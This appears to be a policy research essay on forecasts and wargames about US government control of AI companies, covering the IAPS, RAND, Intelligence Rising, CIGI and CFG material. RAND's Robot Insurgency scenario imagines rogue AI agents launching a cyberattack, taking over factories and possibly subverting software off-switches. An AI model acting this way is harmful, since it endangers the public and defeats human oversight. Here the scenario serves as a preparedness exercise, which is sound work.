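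Participants liked the idea of a consortium mainly because officials would not have to pick a winner and because it could draw on experts from across the industry. One added that it might need only coordination and no government money, so Congress would not have to approve massive spending. Another mentioned OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, and to assist it instead. Participants' doubts were about rivalry between the companies and the current administration's willingness to pursue large public-private collaborations. Six rivals did sign the White House accord of September 2026, but it called only for self-policing, which is much easier than training a model together.

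A contract with a single company would force the government to favor that company over its competitors. But two participants argued that AI companies already want to build AIR-10, so a government contract would bring them money and perhaps legal protection without changing their plans. Companies might also sign because they feared harsher measures later. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since shown that this fear is reasonable but isn't always enough to make a company accept the government's terms.

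Four participants doubted that a government lab could catch up with private industry, which has far more computing power and talent. One suggested a drastic solution in which the government would ban AGI research at private companies and hire the people who lost their jobs.

The only argument for expecting nationalization was that a sudden disaster might make the government want to act decisively. One objection was that officials would probably know enough about the companies' progress not to be caught by surprise. Three participants said the political climate was against nationalization, and others warned of resignations and damage to innovation. Two said officials would probably act after a training run had produced impressive results, because during the run they might not realize what the company was about to build. The IAPS definition requires the takeover to happen during the run.

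Legal compulsion got the lowest probability. Five participants agreed that a military adversary with very advanced AI would make it more likely, and no other argument in the workshop had as much support. The low probability makes sense if participants thought compulsion would be useful mainly in that kind of emergency. Two participants also argued that the government did not need to force companies to build something they were already trying to build.

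That last argument leaves out disagreements about terms. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February 2026, the company had already built the software and was willing to sell it, and no foreign breakthrough had forced officials to act. Even if they had carried out the threat, it would not have counted as legal compulsion in the IAPS forecast, which covers only orders to develop AIR-10.

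### What the historical record suggested

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event happened in them. Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted the 35 innovations into five such classes.

| Reference class | Government-led | Why it might resemble AIR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US economic output | 78% | Training may become too expensive for private firms |
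| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | Hard, uncertain work can put off private investors |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | AI has both beneficial and harmful uses |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | AI will affect many industries, which attracts private firms |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% | Future AI may come from the same kinds of developers as past AI |

These percentages average about 52. Participants also had an interactive tool that let them weight each class. Instead of averaging the classes, it uses a linear regression to estimate how much each feature, such as high cost, raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, and then predicts the result for a technology with all five features. Equal weights gave 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 21 to 88 percent, which is too wide to rule out much.

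The percentages also depend on the choice of cases. The organizers left out technologies that several countries had developed, which excluded the Human Genome Project, which the US government largely funded, but also the railway and the automobile, which came mostly from private business. The net effect isn't obvious. None of the 35 cases was a nationalization, and one participant took this as a reason to think nationalization unlikely.

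Eight of the eleven participants raised their overall estimates because of the historical data, and those who said which class had influenced them mentioned megaprojects most often. But their final estimates were still well below the 52 percent average. In their written reasons, one participant noted that the government has led fewer technology projects since the Cold War, and several thought it was too far behind the companies to lead this one. The best argument for a high estimate is that only a government can afford a megaproject, but that argument is weak for AI because private investors are already paying. Past AI models, the class closest to the subject, had the lowest percentage, at 23 percent. An estimate of 34 percent, between that figure and the average, seems sensible.

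### How much weight the forecast can bear

There were only eleven participants, so if one had answered 90 percent instead of 34, the average would have risen by five points. Three other methods of combining the answers gave broadly similar results, but they can't make up for such a small sample.

Discussion did little to reduce disagreement among participants. Their first estimates predicted their final ones very closely (an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the average interval widened slightly. The two participants with the lowest final estimates became much less certain, including one whose interval widened from 2 to 16 percent to 0 to 35 percent. The persistence of the disagreement suggests that it didn't come from a misunderstanding or from a fact that only some participants knew.

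Good forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the coming year, but there is much less evidence about questions that run for a decade, so that record is a weak reason to prefer the forecasters' 28 percent to the experts' 40. The IDEA protocol is based on the Delphi method, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney could cite only two studies of that method's accuracy over such long periods. They conclude that the true uncertainty may be even greater than the intervals suggest and recommend preparing for both government-led and private development.

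AIR-10 may also be the wrong threshold. Several participants thought officials would care more about a later, more alarming system, and one expected companies to pass AIR-10 "without any government attention". In that case, the government might miss the first AIR-10 but lead the project that builds the first superintelligence, an outcome the 34 percent estimate would not cover.

Participants also made their estimates before the events of 2026, which have weakened some of their arguments. They considered nationalization far outside mainstream politics, yet by June 2026 the president and a left-wing senator were both discussing public stakes in AI companies. *Automatic for the people?*, a Reuters column by Dolan, described nationalization as "back in vogue". Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization has already begun, because it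 starts with equity stakes, dependence on government purchases, export controls and national-security vetoes. None of these measures counts as nationalization under the much stricter IAPS definition, so the events of 2026 are good evidence that the government wants more influence, but weaker evidence that the 34 percent estimate is too low.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. Anderson-Samways and Delaney contrast it with Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*, which both predict heavy government involvement by 2027 or 2028. Forecasters there gave a government project a 13 percent chance of developing the first transformative AI. By July 2025 that figure had risen to 15 percent, while for-profit companies stood at 76 percent, according to Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023).

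On a similar Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), forecasters in October 2024 gave a 10 percent chance that a government project would develop the first AGI. Two years later the figure was 11 percent, but only seven more people had made a forecast, bringing the total to 97. The figure may therefore reflect old opinions more than a considered judgment that the blacklisting of Anthropic changed nothing.

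These figures look much lower than 34 percent, even though they cover government projects in any country, but much of the gap may come from definitions. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87 percent chance that a for-profit corporation would develop the first AGI. That and the 11 percent for a government project add up to 98 percent, so the forecasters apparently treated the two as alternatives. A company working under a government contract would then probably count as a for-profit developer, and perhaps a consortium of companies would too. Without its consortium and contractor forms, the IAPS forecast falls from 34 to 11 percent.

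Metaculus forecasters also expect a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI", with a median date of February 2028, and the first general AI system in November 2030. Together, these answers imply that the government will probably launch a large project before AGI arrives, but that a company will most likely build the AGI. This would fit a program that funds companies through contracts, as the U.S.-China Commission proposed in 2024. The project estimate looks dated, since the early end of its published range, July 2026, had already passed by late October.

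### Takeovers and the DPA

Other forecasts cover a government takeover of any AI company, whether or not that company builds the first AIR-10. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20 percent, based on 82 forecasters. By early June 2026, after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic but before the restriction on Fable 5, the forecast was 23 percent. Control of any company or project would count, even a small firm with a sensitive product.

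Prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, imply higher odds. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) recorded a 37 percent chance in March 2026 that the government would take "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. By June the price implied 40 percent, according to Octagon AI. But traders had bought only 419 contracts in total, which would cost about $170 at that price, so the market is little better than a poll of a few enthusiasts. In April, the price had fallen nine points and recovered within two days for no apparent reason.

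The same problem affects Manifold, where people bet play money. In February 2025, traders there put the chance that the government would nationalize a top American AI company by 2030 at 42 percent. That September, Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* stood at 23 percent, with only a handful of traders. The extra year is unlikely to explain the whole difference. On Metaculus, a question about the nationalization of particular companies before 2030 had only three forecasters by June 2026.

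On March 25, 2026, Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* gave a 13 percent chance that the government would use the DPA to compel Anthropic by July 1. The administration apparently dropped the idea, so the traders were right to think it unlikely. Forecasters did worse on the courts. In early March, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that prediction markets gave only a 28 percent chance that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk would stand. An appeals court upheld one of the two designations in September. This doesn't prove the markets wrong, since events with a 28 percent chance happen fairly often, but it is a reason not to assume that judges will stop the government.

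### Forecasts for a crisis

All these probabilities are averages over many possible futures, including quiet ones, whereas a security scenario usually begins with a crisis. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports median estimates from an earlier workshop, made by small groups of forecasters and experts, usually five or six people per question. They gave the United States a 10 percent chance of restricting the computing power used for AI training by 2025, and a 30 percent chance if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. A disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it drew a public statement of concern from a senior leader of one of five major powers, which is a fairly low bar.

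Participants in the same workshop gave a for-profit company a 70 percent chance of developing the first transformative AI, and a nonprofit, a government project and a nationalized company roughly 10 percent each. They did not estimate how a catastrophe would change the odds of nationalization. The IAPS participants named a sudden disaster and a foreign breakthrough as events that would make coercion more likely, but the organizers didn't ask them how much more likely. An official preparing for such a crisis would find that estimate more useful than the 34 percent.

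## How defense analysts' institutional position shapes the scenarios

Probability estimates can't show how officials and executives would treat each other in a crisis, so planners also run exercises. An exercise's designers decide who plays, what options the players have and how far in the future the scenario is set. These choices can determine much of the relationship between the state and an AI company before play begins. In RAND's series, defense analysts made these choices and were often players too.

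### The Day After format

RAND researchers first developed the Day After method for other security problems, and a 2003 RAND book on defense decisionmaking described it. In the AGI version, usually 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Players don't have to prepare. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and the facilitator leads a discussion of what the government should do. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

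Smith and colleagues explain why RAND chose such a light format. They think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance, so policy will probably develop in response to particular incidents. Officials can still prepare plans for those incidents, and a two-hour exercise is short enough to repeat with many groups.

Notetakers look for the judgments that players struggled to make, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they thought someone should write. All three describe what the government needs. A company's likely reaction could come up as one of the difficult judgments, but only if a player raised it, because nobody in the room has the job of reacting on the company's behalf.

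Players can reject the prepared courses of action or suggest others, and they do both, but in two hours a prepared list is bound to influence what they discuss. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the government is considering a shutdown of digital systems and military options against states it suspects. The published outline doesn't include an order to an AI company.

RAND's Robot Insurgency is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that technology, foreign relations and national politics are much as they are today unless the scenario specifies a change. This saves them from learning an invented world, but it also fixes the government's relations with the companies as they are on the day of the exercise. RAND began running the exercise in the spring of 2025, about a year before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. A player who assumed that relations would stay the same would have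 been wrong about one of the leading American companies.

### Who played Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months and published the results in October 2025. The participant counts for each category add up to 50 places.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
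| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts filled 33 of the places and officials filled 17. There is no category for company staff. Some of the analysts may once have worked for an AI company, but RAND invited them for their knowledge of AI, AI policy and national security, and sought outside analysts in universities and think tanks. The officials came from the departments of defense, state, the treasury and commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. RAND started with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect and people whom invitees or its own experts recommended.

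The players differed widely across the four runs. In the third, nine of the 12 were junior analysts and only one had worked in government, so that run is mostly evidence of how analysts imagine cabinet members would behave. The players in the fourth were all current or former officials, some with years of experience in senior-level decisions. Smith and colleagues report the findings of all four runs together, noting when a point came up in only one or two runs but not which ones, so a reader can't tell whether the officials treated companies differently from the analysts.

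It is reasonable to invite officials to an exercise about what the government should do. But Smith and colleagues argue that varied experience is especially valuable when a problem is as uncertain as AGI. By that standard, someone who has run an AI company's security team would have been worth inviting too.

### What the companies do in the results

By the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the rogue AI agents behind the cyberattack have begun to take over factories. Companies appear in the findings mainly because the government needs something from them.

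First, the government needs expertise. Players wanted to be able to analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and many observed that most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector. Some suggested building this capability inside the government, while others preferred arranging to call on AI companies at short notice. Players also recognized that the government could see little of what the agents were doing unless the owners of the affected networks shared their information.

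The government would also need help with a shutdown. Players in every run wanted to turn off infected robots, vehicles and control systems, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. The government would have to work with the companies that make, sell and operate these machines, some of them foreign. Some players proposed physical off switches, since the agents might have taken over any software switch. In two runs, players worried about the security and civil-rights problems of putting such switches in so many products, and about whether the government could work with so many manufacturers.

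These are sensible concerns about whether a shutdown is practical, but they assume that the companies will want to help. A company might refuse to switch off its products because it disputed the evidence, feared lawsuits from its customers or thought a competitor's products were to blame. The players asked for seven capabilities and five sets of plans, but none of them is a legal power to make a company comply.

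The results include even less about the company that built the rogue agents. Players wanted to be able to trace the agents to their origin or owner, largely to decide how to respond abroad. If they traced the agents to an American AI company, that company would be both the government's best source of technical help and a suspect. Its lawyers might tell engineers not to talk to officials until it was clear who was liable. A player representing the company would have had to decide how much to admit, which seems at least as difficult as the decisions the other players faced.

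The same thing happened when players discussed how to fight the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. A data center usually has a private owner and many customers, including hospitals and banks. Players knew emergency measures would have side effects and asked for more analysis, but a data center owner could have described some of those effects immediately.

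RAND's Viral Uplift exercise was larger, with 119 participants in ten runs, and also included subject-matter experts. Shenk and colleagues report that participants had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, and to decide whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Companies' interests were therefore at least a consideration. However, the players' highest priority was better surveillance for disease outbreaks, which doesn't require any control over AI companies. This suggests that the format doesn't always push players toward control.

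### RAND's exercises for people outside government

RAND doesn't always design its exercises around the president's advisers. In its Business and Civil Society scenario, players take the roles of business and civil-society leaders dealing with problems caused by AI, according to a short description on Society Speaks' discussion page *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). Girven lists technologists and industry leaders among those who took part in the first 52 runs of the wider series. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds and also names academics and international partners among the people they prepare. The table for Robot Insurgency is therefore not evidence that RAND never listens to companies.

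RAND's advice looks quite different when it starts from what companies can do. Cibralic and colleagues used a literature review, interviews and observations from five RAND exercises to look for measures that businesses and civil society could take under existing laws and market conditions. They want AI developers and cloud providers to have separate risk teams, set procedures for passing warnings up to senior managers, and keep written arguments for why their systems are safe. Large customers, investors and insurers could then reward the developers that do this well, for instance by including safety criteria in their contracts. Unions, employers and charities would help people through changes at work.

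In this framework, investors and insurers, who have no seat on the Principals Committee, influence a company without any order from Washington. Cibralic and colleagues also work at RAND, and Predd and Girven both helped write reports on the government exercises, so the difference is hard to attribute to a single defense-analyst outlook. The task probably explains more of it, since people asked what the president should do will mostly propose actions within the president's power.

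Because the framework is limited to existing law and market conditions, a company that wants to ignore its insurer can pay a higher premium or switch insurers. The framework is most useful for companies that are willing to reduce risks, and it leaves the government to deal with those that aren't.

### Intelligence Rising: companies as players

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, created mainly by researchers at Cambridge and Oxford. Unlike Robot Insurgency, it gives companies their own teams, resources and chances to win. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents three facilitators' reflections on 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

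Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents two years. In each turn a team can take up to two policy actions, described in its own words, and divide its research effort among AI projects. The teams choose at the same time and can keep some actions secret. The facilitator decides what happens, often using dice and scores for each team's military, cyber and "soft" power (roughly, its influence). The race ends with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

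The companies usually side with their own governments, but the American ones demand something in return. American officials often want help with autonomous weapons. Some company teams refuse, and in quite a few games they agree in exchange for resources or favorable policies. A game with company teams had therefore produced this kind of conflict before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over such weapons began in 2025. The published RAND exercises had no player who could start one.

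American company teams also deceive their government much more often than Chinese ones do. A company might sign a treaty that restricts research, then continue the research in secret. Company teams spend a lot of time telling governments how important safety is, but many neglect it themselves until late in the game or try to make someone else pay for it. No company team delayed the final system because of safety concerns, though facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Real companies have been somewhat more cautious, since Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model, but none has yet faced the game's final choice.

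Government control tends to grow as the game goes on. Midway through, teams often create joint organizations, such as a safety project among American companies or a partnership with the government to develop AI. Toward the end, the Chinese government often nationalizes its company, while the American government usually stops at a public-private partnership. In these American partnerships, the company often decides whether to deploy the most advanced system, and the government protects it with military force. This arrangement wouldn't meet the IAPS definition of a government-led project.

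Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that American teams very rarely use the Defense Production Act. They suspect that the companies have become too rich and influential by the time a government might want to try it. They also describe the Act as letting agencies nationalize firms or take control of their operations, which goes well beyond what its surviving powers clearly allow. Players who believe this description may see using the Act as a more extreme step than ordering companies to give the military priority.

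The facilitators think nationalization solves the coordination problem most effectively and gives players the best chance of winning, particularly alongside international agreements. However, they use the word inconsistently, counting public-private partnerships as nationalization in one passage and treating the two separately in others. They write that direct competition between states often requires nationalization and that it happened in "a large minority of games", but the number of actual takeovers could be much smaller.

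### How the rules of the game influence the result

The facilitators believed that a complete takeover was acceptable in China but not in the West, and they ran the game accordingly. An American team that tries to nationalize a company may have to pass extra tests. One represents opposition in Congress, and another, which pits the company's influence against the government's, represents a legal challenge. These tests partly explain why American takeovers are rare in the game, so their rarity isn't independent evidence that they would be rare in reality.

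The tests are still reasonable, since a real president would face the same obstacles. Game designers have to make assumptions of this kind, but they can publish them, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues do.

Their evidence has other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, adjudicated the players' actions and wrote about the results. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of their statements about what "often" happens rest partly on memory. The players were also a narrow group. At least 21 games took place in Britain, and only seven are listed as in the United States. Many players worked on AI or AI governance or were training to do so, and five games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Four games were for AI companies.

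Few of the players had any reason to think like the Pentagon, but they still tended to form national blocs and bring companies closer to governments as the technology became more powerful. This makes it harder to attribute such outcomes to defense analysts alone, although the game encourages these outcomes by centering on two rival states.

### Scenarios from Canada and Europe

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures the participants discussed, all set in 2030.

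The five futures differ in how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are close to the lead. In the mildest, AI barely improves. In another, it falls short of AGI but changes the economy and gradually displaces people from decisions. The remaining three involve artificial superintelligence. In the first of these, several actors, which can be companies or states, control their own systems and risk a war. In the second, one such actor controls the only system and might become a global tyrant. In the third, nobody can control the technology.

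This approach makes it harder to assume that government control is safe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend safeguards against a chief executive and a few allies taking control of an AI system inside a company. They want similar safeguards against a political or military leader within a country, and against a single country in the world. A national project would address the first danger but could make the other two worse. They also want governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, which would restrict a state project as much as a private one.

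Canada's position may help explain these recommendations. Canada can't nationalize OpenAI, as Washington might consider doing, and would have to live with whatever the Americans decided. International agreements are among the few ways it could influence a foreign superintelligence project. Security officials were present, but the report doesn't favor control by the security services, perhaps because those services would have belonged to another country.

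*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. The scenarios vary in how quickly AI improves and whether one actor or several dominate its development. CFG names the European Union among those whose economic security and sovereignty would suffer if power became concentrated among model developers, chip suppliers and data center owners.

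In the scenario called Big AI, a series of crises over faked videos pushes the United States toward restrictions on open models by 2027. Investors want closed systems too, and a few companies come to dominate the market. In one ending they control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. The government's restrictions, though meant as a safety measure, help the companies gain power by removing some of their competition. They therefore add to the risk raised in most security scenarios, that the state will have too little control over the leading company.

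Another CFG scenario, Plateau, follows OmniAI, a fictional American company known for releasing its model weights. OmniAI builds a system that is good at persuasion and at finding security flaws. After a fierce internal debate, it releases the weights but withholds some of the software that makes the model a reliable agent, and adds safeguards against misuse. Outsiders soon replace the missing software, and a research group later removes the safeguards. Hackers use the resulting versions to attack small firms and local governments, which then have to buy protection from companies with closed models. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open release of very large models only after these attacks.

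OmniAI's decision is more believable than much of what companies do in security scenarios, because the firm has principles, divided staff and competitors who profit from its mistake. But CFG decided what every actor does, and a written scenario can portray a company in detail without showing whether a real executive would make the same choice.

### The missing seats

Several groups that can change the outcome of a dispute between a government and an AI company rarely have their own players in the exercises. The table gives examples of what each group could do and how the exercises and scenarios discussed here represent it.

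| Missing group | What it could do | How it appears now |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees | Resign, leak a warning or refuse to work on a project | Intelligence Rising treats researchers as part of a resource that teams compete for |
| Investors | Provide money during a dispute, or withdraw it | Investors in CFG's Big AI push companies toward closed systems |
| Cloud providers | Withhold computing power or alert officials to a danger | Intelligence Rising includes Microsoft and Alphabet, but as AI developers |
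| Courts | Suspend a government order or uphold it | Intelligence Rising can represent a company's legal challenge with a dice roll |
| Congress | Give the president new powers or refuse them | Intelligence Rising can represent opposition in Congress with a dice roll |
| Allied governments | Help with a response, or protect their own citizens and firms | Robot Insurgency's players want to coordinate with them |

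RAND had a practical reason to leave lawsuits and votes in Congress out of its exercise, since two hours isn't long enough for either. Early versions of Intelligence Rising included teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor govern it directly, but these teams had little to do and rarely affected the outcome, which was another reason to leave such groups out. Every additional team also makes an exercise slower and harder to run.

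A group's importance depends on what the exercise is about. A judge probably wouldn't affect which country wins a ten-year race, but might decide the outcome of a dispute over a single government order. Cloud providers are an even clearer omission from an exercise about rogue agents, because much of the affected software would run on their computers.

Other designers have included roles outside the executive branch. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes an account of five exercises about abuses of presidential power. The 175 participants played members of Congress, judges, state officials, journalists and civil-society groups as well as cabinet secretaries and military officers. The exercises weren't about AI, but they show that a designer interested in limits on the president can find people to play the officials and groups that might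 enforce them.

### The evidence for bias

Some evidence supports the claim that defense analysts distort the picture. The players in Robot Insurgency were all invited for their government experience or policy knowledge, and they represented only government offices. The scenario's prepared options were also for the government. RAND then recorded the results as things the government should learn, acquire or plan. Each step shifted the portrayal of the company slightly, from an independent actor toward a resource.

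Policy experts at the IAPS workshop, some of them from defense or intelligence, thought a government-led project was more likely than its forecasters did (40 percent versus 28). People who have spent their careers in security agencies may overestimate what those agencies can do, but they may also know more about what the agencies want. The workshop was so small that a couple of unusual answers could explain most of the gap, and the experts' experience also included work for AI companies.

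RAND's funding supports the claim less than its long association with the armed forces might suggest. The funding that Smith and colleagues list comes from RAND's operations and from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of these donors are known for supporting work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. If the money did have an effect, it would more likely lead RAND to study rogue AI agents than to favor the Pentagon.

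### The evidence against it

Writers with no career in defense also predict a large role for the state, most famously in Aschenbrenner's work and in *AI 2027*. Players of Intelligence Rising often arrived at partnerships or takeovers on their own. Some of the plainest demands for public ownership came from a journalist and from a security expert writing with a data scientist. People from such different backgrounds may expect the government to step in simply because governments usually take an interest in powerful weapons.

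Defense analysts also tend to prefer working with companies over seizing them. Robot Insurgency's players wanted a way to coordinate with manufacturers and AI companies. Participants in Two Moonshots wanted to help the companies build faster, and Zelikow and colleagues argued against relying heavily on coercion. These examples count against critics' view that a security background makes people want to nationalize companies. The typical mistake in these exercises is to assume that companies will cooperate, and therefore not to consider what coercion would require.

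The format is also defensible because security officials would lead the response to an attack by rogue agents. The National Security Council exists for such decisions, and a scenario that gave an AI company's chief executive a vote on military options would be unrealistic. The events of 2026 largely support this, since the Pentagon and the NSA held much of the power over AI companies.

But officials can lead a response without deciding alone. The Commerce Department, Amazon, Anthropic and the courts all played a part in that year's disputes. RAND could keep the Principals Committee as it is and have someone in the next room play the company, with instructions to protect its customers, staff and legal position. The officials would still make the recommendation, but they might learn that the company had already sought legal advice.

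On this evidence, the institutional position of defense analysts probably affects what they leave out more than what they recommend. They write for officials, so the main difficulty in their scenarios is whether officials know enough and act fast enough. For much the same reason, a Canadian workshop focuses on international agreements, and a Brussels think tank's concern is European sovereignty. An official who learned only from RAND's version might be well prepared for a hacked power station but unprepared for an AI company that refused to cooperate.

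### AGI as a story that serves the companies

A more radical criticism concerns AGI itself, the subject of the scenarios. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI attracts money and political attention despite its vague definition and uncertain prospects. In his account, stories about a technology that doesn't yet exist make it seem desirable and urgent. He argues that these stories benefit investors and technology companies, weaken democratic oversight and present private firms as the natural guardians of humanity's future.

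Applied to security exercises, this argument implies a risk that defense analysts will adopt the companies' own story and give it official weight, whereas the usual suspicion is that they are too eager to control the companies. A crisis set within 18 months makes AGI feel close, and players who have spent two hours worrying about China may be more willing to give an American company permits, data and money.

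RAND's analysts are more careful than this criticism might suggest. Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical, acknowledge that its definition is contested, and describe their scenario as one possible crisis to prepare for, which doesn't require believing that it is imminent. The charge of hype is also weaker for Robot Insurgency than for scenarios about superintelligence, because AI agents did breach several companies in the summer of 2026, though on a far smaller scale than in the exercise.

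A scenario that is useful for planning can still affect what officials think is likely. Designers could reduce this effect by running some exercises in which a company's claim to have reached AGI turns out to be false, or in which AI improves more slowly than investors hoped. These exercises would give officials some practice in turning a company down. CIGI and CFG both include futures in which progress stalls or levels off.

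### An experiment that could settle the matter

None of the comparisons above can separate the effect of the players from the effect of the design. Intelligence Rising differs from Robot Insurgency in its players, seats, rules, length and subject, so any of these could explain why its companies behave differently. A proper test would use the same scenario and facilitator's script each time and change only who plays and whether the company has a seat.

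RAND could run Robot Insurgency four times, with two groups of defense analysts and two groups of people from AI companies. In each pair, one group, chosen at random, would play the current format, and the other would play a version with a company role. The company player would have private aims and could refuse requests. Afterward, readers who didn't know which version they were looking at would record whether each group recommended compelling the company, whether the company resisted, and whether anyone asked about legal authority.

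If the defense analysts recommended compulsion more often in both formats, their background would explain the result better. If every group became more concerned with legal powers once a company could refuse, the seating would matter more. RAND could test the effect of the prepared options in the same way, by giving half the groups a list that included a compulsory order.

Testing whether giving the company a seat changes what groups recommend would take many more runs than the four in the published report. Players in the same room influence one another, so the 50 places in Robot Insurgency amount to only four independent results. If 20 percent of groups recommended compulsion in the current format and 50 percent did so when the company had a seat, the organizers would need roughly 40 groups in each format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5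 percent significance level. At 12 people a group, that is nearly 1,000 participants.

The number is large but not unreasonable for a center that has already run hundreds of simulations. RAND could start more cheaply by sorting its existing notes by the players' backgrounds to see, for instance, whether groups of officials discuss legal authority more often than groups of analysts. Smith and colleagues already plan to look for trends across runs and scenarios. Sorting old notes would be less reliable than assigning groups at random, because RAND invited different people for different reasons, but it could show whether the full experiment is worth the expense.
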